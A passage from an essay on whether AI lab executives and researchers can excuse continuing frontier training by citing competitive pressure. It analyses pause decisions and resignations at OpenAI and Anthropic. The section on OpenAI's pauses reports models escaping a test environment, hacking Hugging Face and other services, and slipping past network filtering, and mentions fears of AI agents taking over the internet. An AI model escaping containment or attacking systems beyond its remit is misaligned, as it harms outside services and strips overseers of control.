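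Another objection is that a thousand people may work on the run, so that an equal share of the deaths would be 8,000 each. But the relevant number for each person is the difference her own refusal would make. An engineer's refusal might change nothing, if a colleague would take over the same afternoon, or a lot, if nobody else would have noticed a fault. It will usually make much less difference than an executive could make by cancelling the run. Even so, a person who makes no difference is not always innocent. If a hundred people push a lorry off a cliff onto a house when ninety would have been enough, the house would have been crushed without any one of them, but that doesn't make them all innocent.

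One objection concerns tiny chances of vast harm. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says that otherwise he will kill a trillion people by magic. If you think there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that he can do it, refusing carries a thousand expected deaths, yet you would be foolish to hand over the wallet. The case suggests that some probabilities are too small, or too poorly supported, to act on.

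Some lab leaders cannot easily use this objection, because they don't think the chance of disaster is tiny. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley writes that Amodei has repeatedly put the probability of doom at around 15 to 25 per cent. A single training run might still add very little to the total. But if everyone ignored additions of 0.1 percentage points because they were small, two hundred such runs could add about 20 points without any one of them seeming worth refusing.

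### Two different defences

People often say "we could not be expected to stop" together with "stopping would make things worse", but the first is an excuse and the second is a justification. Firmness matters only to the excuse, because even a perfectly brave executive who cared nothing for money or reputation would carry on if he thought that stopping would make a catastrophe more likely.

A leader's defence for carrying on may be that he is under pressure or that he believes it is right. One way to tell which applies is to imagine that he could stop without his shares losing value, his staff losing their jobs or newspapers calling him a failure. He would then carry on only if he believed it was right. Amodei's essays suggest that he would carry on, though more slowly than now.

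### The argument that someone else would build it anyway

The most common version of "stopping would make things worse" is that a rival would build the same thing. This justification is incomplete. The leader has to add that the rival would build it more dangerously, because if the rival would do exactly what the leader does, stopping makes nothing worse.

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, described a chemist called George who objects strongly to chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will work harder at it. If only the outcome matters, George should take the job. Williams thought it absurd to demand this of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that George would think it wrong to accept, not merely more than anyone could ask of him. The example also supports lab leaders less than it seems to, because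 George would do good by holding the work back, whereas a frontier lab tries to build the most capable model it can. Anthropic's supporters would answer that Anthropic makes its competitors more careful, which George could not do by working slowly.

The same argument can serve as an excuse. Erdemović admitted to killing nearly seventy people, and Chiesa thinks he should have been able to plead duress because other soldiers would have killed the victims if he had refused. In Chiesa's view the shooting was still wrong, but refusing would have meant dying without saving anyone, and it is unfair to demand that of a person.

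This excuse depends on two facts, that the victims would have died anyway and that Erdemović would have been killed for refusing. Neither has a close parallel in an AI lab. A competitor might build a dangerous system, but it might also fail, become more careful or come under new regulation. A leader who stops will not be killed for it and will probably still have more money than most people earn in a lifetime.

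The argument that other labs would build the technology anyway is also suspect in itself. If three men each plan to poison the same neighbour, none of them gains permission to go first with a gentler poison. A defender of racing would say that a careful lab is more like a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient. That is a fair reply if disaster is otherwise very likely. But surgeons normally ask the patient, and here the labs create most of the danger themselves, because each keeps building on the grounds that the others will.

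### When stopping gives better odds

Whether stopping makes things worse depends partly on what competitors would do. Suppose that the probability of a good outcome is 0.8 if a careful lab races alongside its rivals, 0.6 if it stops and only the rivals race, and 0.9 if everyone slows down. Let *q* be the probability that the rivals follow if the careful lab stops. Stopping then leads to a good outcome with probability

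0.9*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 + 0.3*q*.

This is greater than 0.8 only if *q* is greater than two thirds. If the rivals have an even chance of following, stopping gives 0.75, five percentage points worse than racing. If a bad outcome meant the death of everyone, that difference would be 400 million more expected deaths. So large death tolls don't automatically favour caution, and the 8 million in the earlier example count against a training run only if the run adds to the risk.

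The answer changes a good deal when any of the three probabilities changes:

| Change to one probability | Stopping is better if the chance that rivals follow exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Careful lab races: 0.7 instead of 0.8 | 33% |
| Careful lab races: 0.85 | 83% |
| Careful lab races: 0.9 or more | Stopping is never better |
| Only rivals race: 0.5 instead of 0.6 | 75% |
| Only rivals race: 0.7 | 50% |
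| Only rivals race: 0.8 | 0% |
| All slow: 0.85 instead of 0.9 | 80% |
| All slow: 0.95 | 57% |

Near the starting values, the result is most sensitive to the careful lab's own 0.8, which is unfortunately the number a leader is most likely to overestimate. If his competitors are just as careful as he is, the 0.6 should also be 0.8, and stopping is worthwhile if there is any chance that they will follow. Mowshowitz's argument that Anthropic induces others to race is a reason to lower the 0.8, since it implies that the careful lab's presence makes the race more dangerous.

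### Who disputes which number

RogerDearnaley used roughly the same figures, 80 per cent and 60 per cent, to argue that stopping alone is a bad bet for someone with Amodei's beliefs. Another user, Afterimage, replied that Amodei probably thinks the risk would be very low, possibly under 1 per cent, if Anthropic were the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If we replace 80 per cent with 99 per cent and keep the other figures, no response from rivals could make stopping the better choice. Neither commenter has special knowledge of what Amodei thinks, and the conclusion depends heavily on a number that outsiders cannot check.

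Amodei's own arguments affect several of the numbers. His fear that authoritarian states will build AI first is a reason to assign a low value to the outcome without careful labs. He also thinks an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, which raises the value of a general slowdown if people use the delay for that work. He did not think so in 2023, when he believed the models were too weak to teach researchers much and that nobody would have known what to do with the time.

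Anthropic has been pessimistic about whether others would follow a lab that stopped alone. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions". On that view, *q* is low until there is an agreement and a way to check compliance. But if one lab waits for an agreement, every other lab can wait too.

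The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued the other side in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that left China out would probably not be enough. Lifland would still pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Development would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

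This proposal seems to be for the whole American industry, but a single lab could try something similar, and it would change the calculation. The two-thirds result assumes that a lab which stops never starts again. Suppose instead that it pauses, sees whether the others follow, and resumes if they don't. Suppose also that the lost time lowers the probability of a good outcome from 0.8 to 0.78. The pause is then better than racing if

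0.9*q* + 0.78(1 − *q*) > 0.8,

which is true whenever *q* is greater than one sixth. If the failed pause costs five points instead of two, the threshold is one third. A leader who rejects a short pause because rivals would probably not follow a permanent halt has answered the wrong question. He can reply that a pause which he might soon end puts less pressure on his competitors, so *q* would be lower as well. That is plausible, but it would have to be a lot lower.

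These calculations also treat a catastrophe that the careful lab causes as no morally worse than one it fails to prevent. Anyone who accepts Woollard's distinction will give extra weight to harm the lab causes. To be justified, racing would then have to improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe by a clear margin, and a leader who thought racing only slightly better than stopping might still have a duty to stop.

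### Relying on both defences

A leader can consistently say that he believes carrying on is right and that, if he is wrong, people should remember the pressure he was under. Lawyers routinely offer alternative defences. But he has to say which one he mainly relies on, because different evidence would count against each.

If a lab leader relies mainly on justification, he should give rough estimates of the odds and say what would change his mind. His complaints about investors and competitors then matter only as evidence of what the competitors would do if he stopped. If he relies mainly on the excuse, he has to concede that stopping would be better, describe what he would lose by it, and argue that this loss is too much to ask of him given the harm he is risking. The example of the training run suggests that this is hard to argue when the losses are commercial.

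A leader who switches between arguments about pressure and arguments about China never has to defend either. When critics question the odds he gives, he talks about the pressure, and when they say he could withstand the pressure, he talks about China. Listeners may think both defences are good, although each is incomplete.

If a lab leader sincerely but wrongly believed that stopping would make things worse, duress is still not the natural excuse, because he made a mistake about the world and did not give way to pressure. He should then be judged on how carefully he formed the belief, including whether he ever asked his competitors what they would do if he stopped.

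## Executives: delaying, limiting or stopping the training of new models

A chief executive who says that competition left him no choice has to explain what he would have lost by refusing. Outsiders could once do little more than guess whether such a claim was true. They now have some evidence to check it against, because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026.

### What an executive can do short of stopping

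Delaying the release of a finished model is the cheapest way to hold back, because the company has already paid for the training and mainly loses sales while it waits. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. But a late release does little to slow research, because staff can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

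Delaying a training run usually sets a lab back more, because it delays later models too. Moving staff from building models to safety work can set it back further, because it weakens the teams that keep the lab competitive, and some of the people moved may prefer to join a rival. A cap on capability would mean refusing to train any model above a set level, even if customers wanted one and competitors sold one.

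A chief executive can normally delay training or transfer staff on his own authority. He would need the support of the board, and in practice of the main investors, to cap capability for long or to stop training new models altogether, because they could replace him with someone who would continue.

| Measure | Who can order it | What it puts at risk | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Chief executive | Sales during the wait | Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models |
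| Delaying a training run | Chief executive | Later releases and the technical lead | OpenAI paused training twice; Anthropic put off its next large run |
| Moving staff to safety work | Chief executive | Research speed, and staff who would rather build models | Anthropic began moving more than 100 people |
| Capping capability | Chief executive with the board | The lead, investors' support and his own post | OpenAI's leaders proposed a cap for the whole industry |
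| Stopping altogether | Chief executive with the board, or the board alone | The company, its jobs and his own post | Neither company did this |

The order is rough, because a release delayed by a year would cost far more than a training run delayed by a week.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026). The pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Some of this work had restarted by the announcement, but OpenAI kept its largest planned runs on hold and continued with smaller ones.

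Altman said the company would act whenever it thought capabilities were moving faster than safety. OpenAI has also pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy. According to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the company had seen signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level.

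On 20 September another model, which was supposed to be working offline, escaped through a gap in the network filtering and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company had to confirm that its fixes worked and finish a further round of simulated attacks before restarting. OpenAI abandoned the training of the model that had escaped and planned a fresh run.

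OpenAI's August and September pauses were separate. They followed different incidents, the September pause was broader, and OpenAI had restarted some of its training in between. 罗 (2026), in the Beijing News commentary *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, also counts September as the company's second halt in three months. The largest runs may be an exception, since OpenAI had put them on hold in August and may not have restarted them before the September pause.

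OpenAI announced the pause on 26 September and the restart on 23 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline training environment and how the company tried to break out of it using its strongest models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had barred internet access.

### What the pauses cost OpenAI

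Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect later releases. The company estimated that its new monitoring would need extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models used. In September it abandoned a training run and lost whatever it had spent on it. OpenAI later said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch. The report doesn't give a figure.

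Altman slowed down in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed that their company was so far behind. Altman's decision suggests that commercial pressure does not make pausing impossible.

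Customers do not seem to have left OpenAI either. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that use was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Astra was presumably far along before the August pause, so its success is weak evidence of how the pause affected later models. It does suggest that a lab can stop some of its training for two weeks without losing its market.

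Altman also decided against selling shares to the public in 2026, saying that a lot of safety work remained. This is a real sacrifice for investors who were waiting to cash out, but the company was losing over $12 billion a quarter and might have had other reasons to wait.

### Pausing after an accident

Both pauses followed security failures that OpenAI could hardly ignore, so they are weaker evidence of Altman's firmness than they first appear. Pausing was right, but it didn't take much firmness, because the company's reputation was already suffering and another escape would have been much harder to defend if training had continued.

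They are still some evidence, because Altman could have patched the gap in the filtering and carried on with the largest models, as a more reckless executive might have done. When he backed a general slowdown in mid-September, he accepted that giving more attention to safety would have a downside but said it would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

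Some people doubted that safety was the reason. 刘 describes online commenters who complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had finished its security work. One suggested that labs might start using safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company stopped a run because it was dangerous or because the model was disappointing. The July and September escapes make this suspicion less plausible in OpenAI's case, since the company had a real security problem to fix.

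Executives need to be prepared to stop a run as well as willing to. During the September escape, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. According to 罗, the team was confused for a time about whether to pause, and two and a half hours passed before somebody ended the run by hand. A chief executive should therefore decide who may stop a run, and on what evidence, before anyone is under pressure to keep it going.

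### Amodei's first essay and the wait for others

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

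His plan included access for outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised immediately. It also asked labs in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, so every measure that would directly slow the technology depended on other people.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may well be right, but an executive doesn't need firmness to accept a slowdown if he loses nothing by it. The essay is good evidence of what he believed in September, but much weaker evidence of what he was prepared to lose.

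Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for voluntary slowdowns. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) highlighted how odd it was for a company in the race to ask for this in their headline, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Altman told his staff that he might try to coordinate a safety pause with rival labs. 罗 reports that Altman and Elon Musk immediately endorsed Amodei's essay and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it a step in the right direction.

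Executives often excuse themselves by saying that they expected competitors to race on whatever they did. That excuse is weaker once those competitors have said publicly that they want to slow down. The competitors may not have meant it, but the obvious way to find out is to propose a short, matched delay, within whatever limits antitrust lawyers set, and see who accepts.

### Anthropic's delay of its next training run

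On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a new model. He said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

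Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. Amodei would like the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as the company's own trial.

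Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If Anthropic's lead over the next American lab were three months, six weeks would use up almost half of it. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. Anthropic also keeps improving its existing models while it waits, so it probably loses less than six weeks of progress.

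Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. They had been trading since 19 November, and the company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Nolan also mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have affected the price. The first minutes of trading are also a poor guide to what investors will think in a year. But an executive who says that shareholders would never tolerate a six-week delay now has to explain why Anthropic's shareholders seemed to.

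### Whether the delay was a real sacrifice

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, a user called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its time and computing power for later stages of their training. The pause would then be part of the normal cycle. This is hard to rule out because nobody outside the company knows its original schedule.

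Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that a false claim this public would provoke an employee into exposing it. RogerDearnaley pointed to the other sacrifices, above all the transfer of researchers. It would be strange to move more than 100 people, some of them senior, merely to disguise a gap in the schedule. The outside evaluators could settle the matter if Anthropic showed them when it had planned to start the run and let them publish what they found.

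The timing of these decisions raises a different doubt. In early September, as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, Fortune (2026) reported on training pauses at both companies. It described them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. By the time Amodei announced the November delay, Anthropic had the proceeds of its share sale, so it could afford to wait more easily than most companies.

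The delay still has value even if the motives for it were mixed. If investors and customers reward a lab for being careful, caution costs less than executives have claimed, and commercial pressure is a weaker excuse for avoiding it. But the more the company gained from the delay, the less we can infer from it about how its leaders would behave if caution were expensive.

Anthropic's six-week delay also came soon after OpenAI's. RogerDearnaley observed that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, had lost about the same amount of time to its safety problems that autumn. Anthropic had no agreement with anyone, but it gave up less ground to OpenAI than it would have if OpenAI had run at full speed all year.

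### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Nine months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction. It removed the commitment in its 2023 safety policy to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

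Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Kaplan claims that stopping would make things worse, which is a justification, not an excuse. But withdrawing the promise also bears on firmness. A promise made in advance helps people hold out because breaking it is embarrassing. Somebody who knows he drinks too much at parties may hand over his car keys when he arrives. If he asks for them back at midnight, he may have a good reason, but his friends will want to hear it. Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition intensified, which is when the promise would have been most useful.

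In the company's defense, if its leaders had concluded that they would not keep the pledge, it was more honest to withdraw it openly than to leave it in place and break it later. Kaplan's argument is strongest against a long or indefinite stop and hardly applies to a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic's conduct in November suggests that its leaders agreed. The drawback is that the November delay was entirely at their discretion, so outsiders cannot predict when they will delay again.

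On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge. The signers, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably had different complaints.

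The duress test applies most strongly to the kind of person the accusation describes, someone who thinks the work is dangerous and carries on with it. Anthropic's main answer is the record of commercial sacrifices that Amodei claims for it, and Nolan presents the new waiting period as a response to some of the critics' concerns. Mowshowitz considers the record more mixed. He thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

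### Anthropic's refusal to lift limits on military use

In the same week that it dropped the pledge, Anthropic resisted a much more direct threat from the US Department of Defense. The department's terms for using Anthropic's model, Claude, prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract and label the company a risk to the military supply chain, which could drive away customers who also worked for the department.

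Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would apply the label. Anthropic sued in March, and its executives told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the company was likely to prove unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

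This case is closer to duress than anything else in the AI race, because a particular official made a particular demand and threatened a penalty for refusing, whereas competitors don't threaten anyone. It would still fall outside the Model Penal Code's section, since the threat was to the company's business and not to anyone's body. But it is a useful moral example, as Anthropic's leaders believed they faced a very large loss and accepted the risk of it.

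Whatever the courts finally decide, the refusal did not destroy the company, which later earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter and completed its record share sale in November. Its leaders could not have known that in February, so people should judge their firmness by the loss they expected.

The refusal is a limited guide to training decisions. Anthropic was defending two restrictions already in its terms, which is easier than giving up something new, and many of its staff and customers admired it for doing so. Slowing a training run wins less admiration, and the harm it might prevent is harder to picture than an autonomous weapon. Still, commercial pressure alone does not easily explain why, within one week, the same leaders gave up a pledge to stop for safety's sake, which they thought pointless, and risked billions of dollars over how the military used their model. They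 apparently gave up the pledge because they no longer believed in it, not because they were too weak to bear the cost.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal for a cap

Hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control was the reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would rise as confidence in safety measures grew. They would also require companies to show that they had suitable safeguards before a model crossed each capability threshold.

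To measure capability for the cap, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. 凤凰网 reports that Pachocki acknowledged that the score is hard to compare between labs and misses much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI's published figures also came from its own internal code, so outsiders couldn't check them. The proposal did not explain who would enforce the cap.

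Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards partly so that more careful companies would not fall behind. This is the reasonable and familiar position that everyone should slow down together. Landymore (2026) mocked it in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wishing sarcastically for somebody with the power to act on Altman's concern.

The joke is a little unfair, because Altman had paused training twice that year and could not impose a cap on Google. But OpenAI could have adopted one for itself by naming a level of capability that it would not exceed before a certain date, or before outsiders had approved its safeguards. A provisional cap with an end date would be a much smaller sacrifice than a permanent one, and it would give competitors something definite to match. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a modest example of a lab adopting a rule that it wants everyone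 to follow.

### What follows from surviving a short delay

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back important training for about a month or more without an agreement with their rivals, and both remained among the leading labs. This disproves the strongest form of the claim that no lab can slow down alone. Unless his company is much weaker than these two, an executive can no longer refuse a delay of a few weeks on the grounds that losing ground to rivals would destroy his company.

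Nobody has shown that a lab can survive a long delay. The harm to the lab probably grows faster the longer the delay lasts. For the first few weeks, a lab can keep selling the models it already has, and most customers won't bother to switch. After six months, a lab that began three months ahead would be about three months behind if its competitors kept up their pace. Customers would then have a reason to leave, and so would researchers who wanted to work on the best models. Investors might accept a single delay with an end date but replace a chief executive who couldn't say when training would restart.

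Both companies were also unusually well placed to delay, limit or stop training. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, and OpenAI had more demand for its $200 plan than it could serve.

A smaller lab that couldn't raise more money without its next model might not survive the same delay, and its chief executive could fairly say so.

### How much a chief executive should be willing to lose

On a lenient reading, reasonable firmness requires a chief executive to accept losses that similar companies have already borne. On a strict reading, it requires him to accept any commercial loss, including his company's lead and his own job, if the harm he is risking is as grave as he says.

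Even on the lenient reading, an executive should delay the next training run by weeks or a couple of months if his company's tests or security fall short, whether or not an accident has forced him to. He should keep to the thresholds his company has published and move enough people to safety work to make use of the time. He should also ask his competitors directly whether they would match the delay. Once the delay threatens his company's place among the leading labs, he has an excuse to resume, even if waiting longer would have been better.

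On the strict reading, the executive must keep holding back until he has met the safety standard he set, even if a rival overtakes him. His board may then dismiss him and appoint someone who restarts the run the next day. He would still have shown the required firmness, because the firmness standard applies to what he does, not to whether he succeeds. He may resume early only if he has good grounds to believe that waiting makes a catastrophe more likely, in which case he is relying on a justification and no longer needs the excuse.

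The strict reading fits better with the reasons for expecting more firmness from lab leaders, since the losses are ordinary hazards of the job and small compared with the harm risked. The lenient reading has the advantage of not asking a leader to give up everything for a result he may not achieve. It is most appealing when the danger is uncertain and the leader has little chance of influencing anyone else, and less so when he has told the public that the danger is grave and that his company can be trusted to respond to it.

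Anthropic's leaders may soon have to choose between the lenient and strict readings of the standard. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company could extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If the work is unfinished in January and OpenAI is about to release a better model, the lenient reading would allow Amodei to start the training run and cite the pressure as an excuse, while the strict reading would require him to keep waiting.

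## Researchers: refusing work, resigning and speaking publicly

A researcher cannot postpone her company's next training run the way Amodei did in November, but she can refuse to work on it, resign, or say publicly what she thinks of it. These actions require different sacrifices and achieve different things, though people often group them together as "taking a stand". A researcher who is obliged to do one of them may not be obliged to do the other two.

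### Refusing a task while staying

Refusing works best when the person who refuses is hard to replace. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and that Google postponed the feature. If a new graduate had refused, the manager would probably have given the task to someone else. Refusals like this seldom become public, so nobody knows how common they are at frontier labs.

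The usual consequence of refusing work is a poor review, duller work or the loss of a manager's trust. The researcher could also be dismissed, because employers in California can dismiss most staff for any reason the law does not forbid. At Anthropic, at least, one kind of refusal has become easier, because staff are moving from model-building to safety work and asking to join them is hardly disloyal.

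Objecting to a plan is milder than refusing to carry it out, and it sometimes succeeds. William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. His *Principles for the AGI Race* says that the first draft of the company's safety policy did not rule out releasing a model that OpenAI had rated a "critical" risk, a level that included helping someone create a disease that could kill millions. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release "high" or "critical" models unless it could lower the risk, and OpenAI did so. He remained uneasy because the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

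A researcher who privately tells her manager that she won't work on a run, and accepts the consequences, has resisted as fully as one who announces her refusal online, because the firmness test is about whether she gave way. It is less clear whether a researcher has resisted if she avoids the work without explaining why, as some of the policemen at Józefów did by keeping busy elsewhere. She takes no part in the run, but her manager reassigns the work without learning that anyone objected.

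### Resigning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

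Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. Staff must work there for six months before they own any of their shares, and Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left after four. He still had shares in OpenAI, which made the loss easier to bear. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Outsiders can't easily check a fear about the future, but a researcher who waits to see safety compromised before acting may act too late.

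Resigning, unlike refusing a single task, guarantees that a researcher stops contributing to the lab's work. The direct effect on the company is usually small, since a lab that loses one pretraining researcher can hire another. Any further effect comes mostly from other people learning why the researcher resigned.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic shortly before Coxon did and said nothing in public for about three months. He had joined in October 2024 and risen to lead a research infrastructure team. In November, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) explained that he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He thinks the company has accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself and by putting competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google. He also gives it a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices. Leaving was itself a form of resistance,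 because he gave up work he was proud of when he came to doubt that it did any good. The letter also gave his former colleagues his reasons to consider.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, seems to have wanted something between leaving quietly and speaking out. He posted his resignation letter in February 2026 and writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had expected to say goodbye and then enter "a period of quiet". In the letter he warned of a world "in peril" but gave almost no specifics, as Landymore complained in *Doom and Gloom*. Sharma was entitled to keep his reasons to himself, but readers of a vague public warning become alarmed without learning what to do about it.

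A quiet resignation counts as resistance to taking part, but it does not fulfil any duty to warn that the researcher may have. That duty depends mostly on whether she knows something important that outsiders cannot learn from anyone else. She can leave without a word if she dislikes the general direction of the industry, but not if she has seen a company hide a dangerous test result.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the shares at risk

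OpenAI once put far more direct pressure on departing employees than competition does. Its exit agreements threatened to take away shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars, if they said anything negative about the company. Saunders writes that OpenAI kept these agreements secret from current employees and refused to negotiate over them. He had planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid causing trouble for people who still thought it was worth staying, but the agreements broke his trust completely.

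Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign an exit agreement that included a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which put his vested shares at risk. The New York Times valued the shares at about $1.7 million, and he estimated that they made up around 85 per cent of his family's wealth. In May, after Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares, though he could not have known that he would when he refused to sign. He later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that has argued for a pause in AI development.

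Kokotajlo's situation was closer to duress than Coxon's. Coxon turned down shares he had not yet earned, which is more like declining an attractive offer. Kokotajlo stood to lose something he already had, and a particular company was demanding something in return for letting him keep it. The Model Penal Code would still not count a threat to property as duress, but it is harder to be so strict when judging someone morally. A colleague with three children who signed the same agreement could fairly ask for some understanding. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that an ordinary employee with a great deal to lose could hold out, but it does not prove that everyone was obliged to.

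### Speaking publicly

Two Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at over 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

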